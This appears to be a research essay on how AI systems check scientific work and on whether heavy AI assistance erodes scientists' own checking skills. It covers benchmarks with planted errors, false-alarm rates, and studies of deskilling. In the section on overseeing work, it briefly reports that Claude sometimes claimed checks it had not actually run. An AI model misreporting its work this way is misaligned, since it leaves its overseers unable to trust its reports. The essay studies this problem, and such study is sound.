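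Language models can supply some of the missing knowledge. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), three small OpenAI models assigned dimensions to the quantities in physics problems. A checker then compared the answers with reference records and let the model revise them once. This raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 15 points for GPT-4.1 mini, but only 2 points for GPT-5 mini, the newest of the three. On a problem about sand grains, every initial answer was right, but six runs failed because the checker's corrections or sources did not pass a consistency test.

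Scientists can probably hand over most unit checking soon, but even a perfect unit checker would miss a wrong factor of 2.

### Tests of physical laws

Engineers who simulate structures have standard tests for their code. *FEM-Bench* (2025) lists several, including whether the forces balance, whether a symmetrical problem has a symmetrical solution, and whether the answer settles toward one value as the grid gets finer. These tests are easy to automate. The system in *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (2026) tests each function in an AI-written program, then the functions together, and then the results against physical principles. It also compares the program with a checklist written by people.

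*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) tested models on LAMMPS, a program that simulates moving molecules. It reports that models can write routines to check the conservation of energy and momentum, but that an expert still has to judge which checks suit a simulation. For example, the total energy of an isolated box of molecules should stay constant. If the simulation holds the temperature fixed instead, heat flows in and out and the energy should vary, so a test for constant energy would wrongly report an error.

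*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) found that lightweight automatic checks of mathematical reasoning can reject a claim that is true under the problem's assumptions. For example, a checker that tries random numbers will reject √(x²) = x because it fails for negative x, but the step is correct if x is a length.

A simulation can also pass such tests while solving the wrong equation. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) describes a way to catch this error in programs written with MOOSE, a simulation toolkit whose code states its mathematics explicitly. Software reconstructs the equation the code solves and compares it with the one the user intended. The researchers built 220 test cases for this method. It depends on MOOSE's explicit structure, and someone still has to specify the correct equation.

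### Screening published numbers

A computer can run the GRIM test on thousands of averages in a second, but it can't determine from an average alone whether the answers were whole numbers. Other automatic checks compare the values in a dataset with each other. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) tested three of these checks on the kind of data researchers collect from published papers to train AI models, with errors planted in about 15% of the records.

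| Check | Errors caught | Flags that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| A physical identity that links the values in a record | 33% | 99.8% |
| Agreement with other reports of the same value | 58% | 98% |
| A model-based audit | 72% | 84% |
| All three together | 81% | 85% |

Checks based on physical identities, such as density equaling mass divided by volume, are almost never wrong, but they work only if the record includes all the quantities they need. Together, the checks caught every error of unit or scale. Most of the errors they missed had produced plausible values, and people are also most likely to overlook errors of that kind.

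### AI reviewers of papers

In 2025, AI models were poor at finding errors in whole papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested them on SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it flagged matched a known error, though a few of the others may have been real errors that nobody had listed.

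A year later, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on 29 of the SPOT errors, all in equations or proofs from mathematics and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%). The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model but divides a paper into parts and reviews each in depth, found 26 (89.7%).

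The rise from 21% to 90% overstates the progress. The 2025 test included duplicated images, which o3 never caught, and Son and colleagues graded the answers more strictly. In four attempts, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs. The newer model may also have been trained on some of the published corrections.

Planting errors in new papers avoids that last problem. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. Zubeldia and colleagues compared 12 systems, including their own, Skepthical. It checks algebra and units with software, recalculates numbers in Python and reads the cited papers. The table compares it with the best single model, GPT-5.5, which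 worked from detailed instructions but had no tools:

| Planted errors | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

Reading the cited papers helped a lot in astrophysics but not in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew that literature.

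Results in other fields are similar. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. For each of the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted something a reader needs. In one paper he had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) used 74 papers from eight subject areas, and its best system found 71.6% of the planted errors.

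The medical journals' human reviewers found only about 30% of the major errors in their test papers. The AI systems were tested on different papers and errors, but the gap is large enough that current systems are probably better than a typical reviewer at finding errors of this kind, such as a wrong number or a contradiction between the abstract and the results.

### False alarms

A system can catch every error by flagging every article. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) gave articles from eight journals to three openly available models, which flagged most of them as containing "clear errors". For six of the journals, one model flagged more than 90% of the articles, and a flag from such a model gives a scientist almost no information about whether an article is flawed.

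Better systems raise fewer false alarms, but the rate depends on the kind of error. When Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the systems on unaltered papers, fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false. But among flags about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers. Skepthical's own mathematics module classified these flags as true or false, so it may have mislabeled some real errors as false alarms.

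In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 possible mistakes that a GPT-5 system had flagged in published AI papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. *scicode-lint* (2026) reports that 62% of its tool's findings in scientific code were right and that the tool found real bugs in the code of 75% of the papers it checked. A scientist who followed up every finding from that tool would therefore waste more than a third of her effort on false alarms, but she would usually find something worth fixing.

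Tests with planted errors can make a tool look more accurate than it is in practice. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that caught 67 of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors with no false alarms. When the program ran all its checks on real papers, another AI model reviewed 379 of the findings and judged 60% false and 14% correct. Many of the false alarms came from references without an identifying code, which the program had to look up by title.

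Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper. He did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many of the comments that didn't match a planted error were right. Authors tried Google's tool on their own papers before submitting them to two computer science conferences. More than 90% found it mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

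### Filtering proofs before an expert reads them

A mathematician with hundreds of AI-written proofs may accept an imperfect filter if it removes most of the wrong ones and keeps nearly all the right ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) describes such a filter. One AI model splits a proof into parts and lists possible errors in each part and in the whole. Another examines every suspected error 16 times, judging each time whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The filter rejects the proof if the second model confirms at least one error often enough.

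Nie and colleagues set the filter's cut-off so that it rejected at most 5% of the correct solutions. With an older open model, the filter then rejected 58% of the wrong solutions to research-level problems, and 70% and 85% on two sets of competition problems. A vote among 16 judgements of the whole solution rejected 36%, 38% and 69% on the same three sets. They chose the cut-off using the same problems they tested it on, so a cut-off fixed in advance might reject more than 5% of the correct solutions.

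Suppose 10 of 100 proofs are correct. At the research-level rate, the filter rejects 52 of the 90 wrong proofs and at most one correct one. The mathematician then has about 47 proofs to read instead of 100, which saves half her time, but about 80% of them are still wrong, and she needs as much skill as before to tell which.

When Nie and colleagues ran the method with stronger models, it also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions held after corrections. In another paper, the method caught a mistake that both people and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

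### Choosing a check and interpreting a failure

Whether an agent checks anything can depend on its instructions. In the astrophysics test, Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code the same tools with two different sets of instructions. When they asked it in one sentence to write a referee report, it read the papers, ran no calculations and found 29% of the errors. With 978 lines of instructions on what to check, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts and found 61%. Even then it never opened a cited paper, although it could have. Schwartz had a similar experience with Claude, which ran each check within minutes once he named it.

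A stronger model seems to need less guidance on what to look for, at least for the kinds of error in this test, so this weakness may not last. GPT-5.5, working without tools, found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence request and 61.3% with the long instructions. The long instructions still helped in machine learning, where they raised its score from 64% to 81%.

Models also have trouble interpreting a failure, as with the false alarms about mathematics. Nie and colleagues found that it helps to ask about one suspected error at a time. On research-level problems, their model ranked a wrong solution as more doubtful than a correct one only 68% of the time, but it ranked a serious error above a harmless or imaginary one 90% of the time. However, it can judge only errors that a person or another model has already suspected.

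### Approving assumptions instead of checking the work

Two proposals from November 2026 accept that machines will do most of the checking and keep people for a few decisions. One is the Lean system that Medvedev and colleagues built, in which a person reviews only the assumptions and conclusions. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose that several programs check each claim and that a person steps in at four points:

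- Before the checks, she states the claims and what would count as confirming them.
- Afterwards, she reviews how the AI interpreted anything ambiguous.
- She decides what to do when a check tested something other than the claim.
- At the end, she accepts or rejects the verdicts.

Both proposals save a scientist much effort only if approving takes less work or skill than checking, which is clearly true for some decisions. For example, Eigner and colleagues tested the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x of zero or more, is 0.37. Their system split the claim into two readings, that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and that it rounds to 0.37. Two of the system's three programs proved the first reading false and the second true, because the maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Whoever made the claim can say at once which reading she meant, without following either proof.

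Approving an assumption about the world is harder. In the coffee problem, Claude Sonnet 5.5 assumed that the cup loses 25 watts per square metre for each degree it is hotter than the room, and that the cup itself stores no heat. Its answer was about 22 minutes. GPT-6.1 Sol chose a different cup, included the heat stored in it, and got 30 to 32 minutes. The reviewer approved both, after reading 25 lines of one proof and 16 of the other. Cooling time is inversely proportional to the rate of heat loss, so if the true rate were 15 instead of 25, Claude's calculation would give about 37 minutes.

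One approved proof gave a population of about 5,870 fish for the lake, and the other gave about 3,390. The first agent's estimates ranged from about 2,830 to 17,000, depending on how easily it assumed surveys detect fish. Anyone approving one of these values needs to know how often surveys miss fish, just as an ecologist checking the estimate without Lean would. The system saves an ecologist from checking the algebra, which may take most of the hours but probably doesn't take the most expertise. Medvedev and colleagues seem to agree, since they say that researchers will need "solid world models" and fluency in a formal language such as Lean.

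A person reviewing a list of assumptions may also miss what it leaves out, as the AI reviewers missed Litvak's omissions. Neither group planted a bad assumption to see whether people would approve it. Eigner and colleagues ran their system on only two claims and did not carry out the later human steps.

### When every tool agrees

The best argument for having machines do the checks is that otherwise the checks often won't be done. Jayaram and colleagues estimate that submissions to three large AI conferences will rise from about 45,000 in 2025 to 74,000 in 2026, and reviewers can't read so many papers closely. AI reviewers don't get tired, and they have improved quickly. They may soon outperform most human reviewers at finding errors that somebody can point to in the text. Grosso and colleagues describe ways of training models on physicists' judgements and on rules such as conservation laws,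 which could help the models choose better checks.

Several tools can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose a paper claims that a drug raised the recovery rate by a fifth, from 40% to 48%. An AI system misreads this as a rise of 20 percentage points, to 60%, and writes one test in Python and another in R. Both tests will compare the data with 60% and give the same result. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that their system has this weakness, because a single AI model translates each claim for all the programs. They warn that a claim that every tool misreads in the same way "will look clean", and that only a person who knows what the claim meant will notice. Using different models helps less than it seems to, because they can also share a mistake, as three did when they missed the flaw in Hsu's criterion.

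Better average scores don't resolve this objection, because a benchmark counts only errors its makers knew about. But human reviewers share misreadings too, and Eigner and colleagues require the system to write down how it interpreted each claim, which makes misreadings easier to catch.

A scientist can measure how far to trust a checking tool in her own field by trying it on ten results that she has fully verified. She can change a sign in one, a unit in another and the meaning of a claim in a third, delete a necessary assumption from a fourth, and count how many of these four errors the tool reports. The six unaltered results show how often it raises false alarms. She can also test a single check, as Eigner and colleagues suggest, by changing something that ought to matter and running the check again. If she leaves the amount in the urine out of the drug total and the check still passes,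 it was not testing whether all the drug is accounted for.

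## Which checking skills heavy AI assistance exercises least

Planting a realistic error takes much the same skill as finding one, and most scientists learned that skill by doing work that AI agents can now do. An ecologist who has typed up hundreds of bird counts from field notebooks knows what a careless observer's counts look like, perhaps with too many tens and twenties. Her students may instead give the notebooks to an agent and see only the averages.

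The students are working with heavy AI assistance, which means that an AI system does most of the derivation, coding, analysis or laboratory work and a person mainly directs and reviews. The worry that this will weaken people's ability to check results depends on four premises:

1. Each checking skill is a by-product of particular ordinary work.
2. AI takes over some kinds of that work more than others.
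3. People lose a skill they don't use, or never develop it.
4. Reviewing an AI system's output does not replace the lost practice.

If all four are true, people should lose the skills they practice through the work that AI takes over most completely. A natural guess is that these are knowledge of the apparatus, code reading and familiarity with raw data, and that unit checking declines least.

### Where the skills come from

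Some checking skills come almost entirely from ordinary work. A physicist learns how a loose connector behaves by handling connectors, or from somebody who has, because no textbook lists the faults of her particular detector.

But people can learn other checks directly. Physics courses teach dimensional analysis, new nurses learned the signs of infection from cues that researchers had written down, and anyone can learn the GRIM test from one article. Doing the work also doesn't guarantee the skill. In the two sets of physics exams described earlier, fewer than one in ten solutions included an explicit check of the answer, although the students had spent years deriving formulas.

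Ordinary work familiarizes people with typical values and typical faults, but the habit of checking seems to need teaching, so the first premise is too strong. When AI does that work, the skills that suffer most should be those that depend mainly on familiarity that nobody has written down.

### Which work AI takes over

About three months after the C-parameter project, Schwartz wrote that he used language models for all of his research and hadn't compiled a program himself in months. He still wrote some of his Mathematica code, and he still wrote his papers because writing helps him think. He typically had four or five projects running at once and moved between them, checking output and sending new prompts.

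Schwartz expects laboratory work to change much less. He advises students to consider experimental science, where a physicist may have to reach into a cramped vacuum chamber and tighten a bolted joint by feel. But he is a theorist judging laboratory work from outside, and the A-Lab's robots already mix, heat and measure powders. Noble (2026), in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, expects jobs to disappear where AI fully automates a laboratory process. She also thinks that experimental biologists, physicists and chemists may now have to master data analysis.

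AI therefore takes over different work in different fields. A theorist may hand over nearly all the algebra and coding, while a microscopist still runs the microscope but hands over the image analysis. Some of this division of labour is old. In large physics experiments, most people analyse data from equipment they have never repaired, and professors have long left coding and bench work to their students. With heavy AI assistance, the students may not do that work either.

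### Skills that fade

The best evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from medicine. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a study of Polish specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced an AI system that flags adenomas, a type of precancerous growth, in live images. The specialists could use it on some days but not others.

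In the three months before the AI system arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of six percentage points, or about a fifth.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain the result. For example, the patients whom doctors examined without AI may have had fewer adenomas than the earlier patients. Yuichi Mori, a co-author, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect. The group suggests that regular use of AI makes doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, the doctors may have lost concentration more than skill, and concentration probably returns faster.

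The result applies best to scientists who look for faint features in images or traces, such as microscopists or astronomers inspecting spectra. It provides little evidence about skills like deriving a formula. These doctors still did every colonoscopy themselves, which suggests that operating an instrument is not enough to keep a person alert to what it shows.

Forgetting can also happen without AI. A 2018 study followed accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

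### Skills that never form

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether trainees develop a skill when they use AI, rather than whether experienced people lose one. They ran a randomized trial at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half could use an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could supply complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

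The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.74). The paper reports this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions.

The trial is unusual in reporting skills separately. The gap between the groups with and without AI was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison in advance, so they treat it as exploratory. They explain the pattern by noting that both groups read code during the tasks, but the group without AI ran into more errors and fixed them alone.

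The trial's results apply fairly well to scientists learning a new analysis package, who are in much the same position as these programmers. However, the quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody knows whether the gap would remain after months of using Trio.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested a more basic ability in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved problems either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

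| Experiment | People after exclusions | Solved without AI: AI group and control group | Skipped: AI group and control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

The first experiment's estimate of the harm is probably too high. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI in the second experiment, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

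The participants had 10 to 15 minutes with the AI, too little time to forget fractions, so the result reflects effort more than skill. Effort still matters for checking, because a scientist can skip a sanity check as easily as these people skipped a problem, and usually nobody notices. But a scientist has more reason to make the effort, since her name is on the paper, while the participants were paid a flat fee for tasks they had no stake in.

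### Whether reviewing counts as practice

People who review AI output all day might learn from the reviewing instead. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(Im)Paired Programming* with 54 computer science students, who built a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited the files directly, so the students mainly wrote prompts and reviewed changes. The other group had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups then answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing all of it.

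The agent group produced better pages but understood them much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Students who reviewed the agent's changes carefully, accepting them one file at a time, answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. However, the careful reviewers had known more about web programming at the start, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

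Both groups then had 20 minutes to add features without the agent, and they did about equally well. The agent group had started from better code, which made up for understanding it less. In a laboratory, a similar gap in understanding could go unnoticed for a long time, because the next result would also look fine.

There is some evidence that a more active kind of review works. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of 25 people in their AI group and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant:

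| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
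| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People chose these approaches themselves, and the groups are tiny, so the scores may partly reflect who was keener to learn. Even so, the people who left the debugging to the AI scored lowest, and debugging is the part of programming closest to checking a result.

People's reports about their own learning are inconclusive. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 64.2% reported significant learning benefits from AI. But 64.2% also named skill degradation as a challenge, and 64.2% named reduced understanding of generated code.

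Reviewing seems to be weaker practice than doing the work, at least for programmers and over an hour or two. Nobody has measured whether a scientist who has reviewed AI analyses for a year understands data less well than one who did her own.

### Ranking the skills by risk

The table ranks eight checking skills by risk. A skill is at high risk if people lose most of their practice at it and no machine can do the check instead. No study measures these skills separately in scientists who use AI, so the order is an inference from the evidence above and from what machines can already check.

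| Skill | Work that trained it | What remains under heavy assistance | Whether a machine covers the gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing implausible data | Recording, cleaning and plotting data | Looking at finished plots and averages | Partly. Software catches wrong units and scales but misses many plausible wrong values | High |
| Knowing the apparatus | Building, calibrating and repairing it | Almost everything where people run the instrument, only logs and settings where AI does | Hardly at all | High in automated laboratories, low elsewhere |
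| Reading code | Writing and debugging programs | Running the program and looking at its output | Partly. Tools find many bugs but raise false alarms | Fairly high |
| Choosing limiting cases and conservation tests | Long derivations and simulations | Naming tests for an agent to run | Partly. Agents run tests well but choose them less well | Medium, higher for trainees |
| Recomputing by a different method | Solving a problem twice, or comparing answers with a colleague | Asking for a second method | Partly. Different models can share a mistake | Medium |
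| Judging effect sizes | Planning studies and reading a field's results | Reading results, perhaps more than before | A little. Models can forecast some results | Medium |
| Estimating orders of magnitude | Rough calculations by hand | A chance to estimate every number an agent reports | Partly. Software can look up typical values, but models estimate unevenly | Fairly low |
| Checking units | Algebra by hand | Very little | Mostly, if the program records its units | Low |

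Heavy AI assistance gives people the least practice in getting to know raw data, because agents can do nearly all of the work that teaches this skill in almost every field. The ecologist came across careless observers by accident while typing up the notebooks. If an agent cleans the counts correctly, her students have no reason to open those notebooks. The closest evidence is the Polish study, which is about images rather than tables.

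Scientists are less likely to lose their knowledge of the apparatus than one might guess, because most who use instruments still handle them. Where an AI system runs the experiment, this may be the skill most at risk, since no software can replace someone who knows that a connector was loose last summer. For readers who expect automated laboratories to spread quickly, it belongs at the top of the table.

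The evidence on code is mixed. Shen and Tamkin found their smallest gap in code reading, which counts against the guess. But tracing one number through a program, or asking where a constant came from, is a way of looking for faults, and that skill showed the largest gap. The people in that trial also used a chatbot and handled the code themselves, whereas Balepur and colleagues' students used an agent and had trouble even recalling what was in their own programs.

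When an agent does all the algebra, a physicist has almost no units to check. Unit checking still ranks lowest in risk, because software can do most of it and a person can relearn the skill quickly. Physicists probably get more practice at estimating sizes and judging effects, since every report from an agent contains numbers, but only if they make their own estimates before looking at the agent's.

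### Overseeing work one never learned to do

Osano argues that the competence people need to oversee AI is the one that AI-assisted study is least likely to build. The argument builds on the point that unbounded checks take roughly the same competence as doing the work. Students learn to judge whether a model suits a problem by building models, which AI can now do for them.

One of Osano's examples is a lake whose fish stock P changes according to

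dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K) − H

where r is the growth rate of a small stock, K is the largest stock the lake can support and H is the yearly catch. A student asks an AI system for the largest sustainable catch, and it gives the standard answer, rK/4. If r is 0.5 a year and K is 10,000 fish, that is 1,250 fish a year.

The algebra is correct, but the advice is dangerous. Setting dP/dt to zero gives the stocks at which growth exactly replaces the catch:

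P = (K/2) × [1 ± √(1 − 4H/(rK))]

For a catch of 1,250, the square root is zero, so the only balance point is 5,000 fish. If one bad year pushes the stock below that, it keeps falling until no fish are left. If the lake can support only 9,000 fish, the largest sustainable catch is 1,125, so taking 1,250 every year will empty the lake. With a catch of 1,000, there are two balance points, about 7,200 and 2,800, and the stock recovers from any shock that leaves it above the lower one.

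A student learns that the two points merge at the maximum by solving this equation herself. Without that experience, she might substitute 1,250 into the formula, see that it balances and accept it.

Osano draws on the "ironies of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. When a machine does the routine work, its operator has to handle whatever the machine can't, but gets less and less of the practice this requires. Osano adds that students judge their own understanding poorly, so they may not notice that they can't check a result and may never ask for help.

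Osano reports no experiment and acknowledges that students may need to do the work by hand only because mathematics teachers have always taught that way, and that AI might build the same understanding by another route.

One objection is that a supervisor may now run more checks than ever. At the speeds Schwartz reported, Claude takes about two hours to run cross-checks that would take a student a year. A supervisor who orders them gets a year's worth of practice at choosing tests and seeing their results. Schwartz says he is learning a great deal every day.

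This argument works well for experts like Schwartz, but it covers only part of the skill. He knew which checks to ask for because he had long experience in the field, and Claude sometimes reported checks it had not really done. A supervisor who can't tell a real check from a fake one gets misleading feedback, however many checks she asks for.

The other objection is that people gave up calculating by hand without much harm. Teachers feared that pupils who used calculators would stop understanding numbers, and on the whole this did not happen. Osano accepts this but explains that pupils learned arithmetic before they relied on calculators, and that calculators could do only arithmetic, so pupils still had to set up the problem and interpret the answer. Calculators are also reliable at what they do, whereas an AI system can be wrong in fluent, confident prose.

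The comparison with calculators suggests that people can safely give up a skill when a tool does one narrow job by fixed rules and leaves the rest to them, as a unit checker does. It doesn't extend to an agent that chooses the model, cleans the data and writes the conclusion. Calculators also worked out well partly because schools deliberately taught number sense to replace the lost practice.

### Established scientists and trainees

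Schwartz gives second-year doctoral students projects with established methods and a clear goal, so that they can learn the techniques and he can check their work. He chose the C-parameter problem for Claude because it was this kind of project. He estimated that it would take one to two years with a student, three to five months alone and two weeks with Claude. He notes that this sort of grunt work is one of the main ways graduate students learn, and that he is relieved to delegate it.

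Supervisors face a strong temptation to give projects to AI instead of students. Working with a student was already slower than working alone, and supervisors did it anyway, partly to train people. Now the student takes at least 26 times as long as the AI system. The projects that suit beginners best are also the ones a supervisor can most safely give to an agent, because she knows roughly how they should come out.

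AI assistance also makes it harder to see which trainees are falling behind. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more at the start built better pages with the chatbot. With the agent, novices and stronger students built about equally good pages, and the difference between them showed only in their answers to questions about their code. A supervisor who judges students by their finished analyses could therefore miss a student who can't explain her own work.

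Established scientists already have these skills, so the danger for them is losing them. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell within three months, but the accountants had used their system for more than a decade, and nobody knows how quickly scientists would lose their ability to spot bad data.

Many people are experts in some areas and beginners in others. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers with more than seven years of experience also learned less about the new library if they had AI, though the groups were small. An experienced biologist whose agent builds her first climate model is a beginner at judging climate models. If Noble is right that experimentalists now need more data analysis, many will be learning it with heavy AI assistance, which seems to be the worst way to learn it.

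### Practising before delegating

Mori says deskilling has no established solution. Osano proposes that students learn a type of work well enough to understand and check it before they routinely delegate it. This proposal hasn't been tested as a whole, and no one knows how much unaided work is enough.

One part of the idea is better supported, that an AI system does less harm if it doesn't hand over the answer. Osano cites a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice than students who never had the tutor, but worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints and withheld answers did not cause this harm.

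The fractions experiments gave results in the same direction. In the second, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Bastani's.

Working unaided is hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. The main trial relied on screen recordings. Students in Balepur and colleagues' study preferred the agent to the chatbot because it was quick and easy, even though they recognized that they understood their code less well with it. Osano suggests moving practice into class time, on paper and mostly without grades, so that students gain nothing by having AI do it.

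Occasional days without AI may not be enough to maintain a skill. The Polish doctors had such days throughout the three months, but on those days they found fewer adenomas than before. Their detection rate might have fallen further without this practice.

Another approach is to make people notice how much thinking they hand over to AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that metacognitive feedback, which draws people's attention to their own thinking, reduces how much they rely on AI assistants. Relying less on an assistant is a step towards keeping a skill, but it doesn't show that people have kept it.

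A scientist can also practice on the agent's mistakes. When a result looks wrong, she can spend half an hour looking for the cause herself before telling the agent. This would preserve the practice in finding and fixing errors that seems to have helped the programmers without AI. It would take little time because she would do it only for results she already doubts, but nobody has tested it.

If a new doctoral student has only one month to work without AI, she should probably spend most of it on raw data and the instrument. She could calibrate the instrument, take a small set of measurements, and clean and analyse them herself. She could then give the same raw data to an agent and check every difference between the two analyses to find out which was wrong. A month of algebra would be less useful, because a textbook or a unit checker could later give her more of what it taught. The exception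 is a theorist, who should probably spend the month on derivations.
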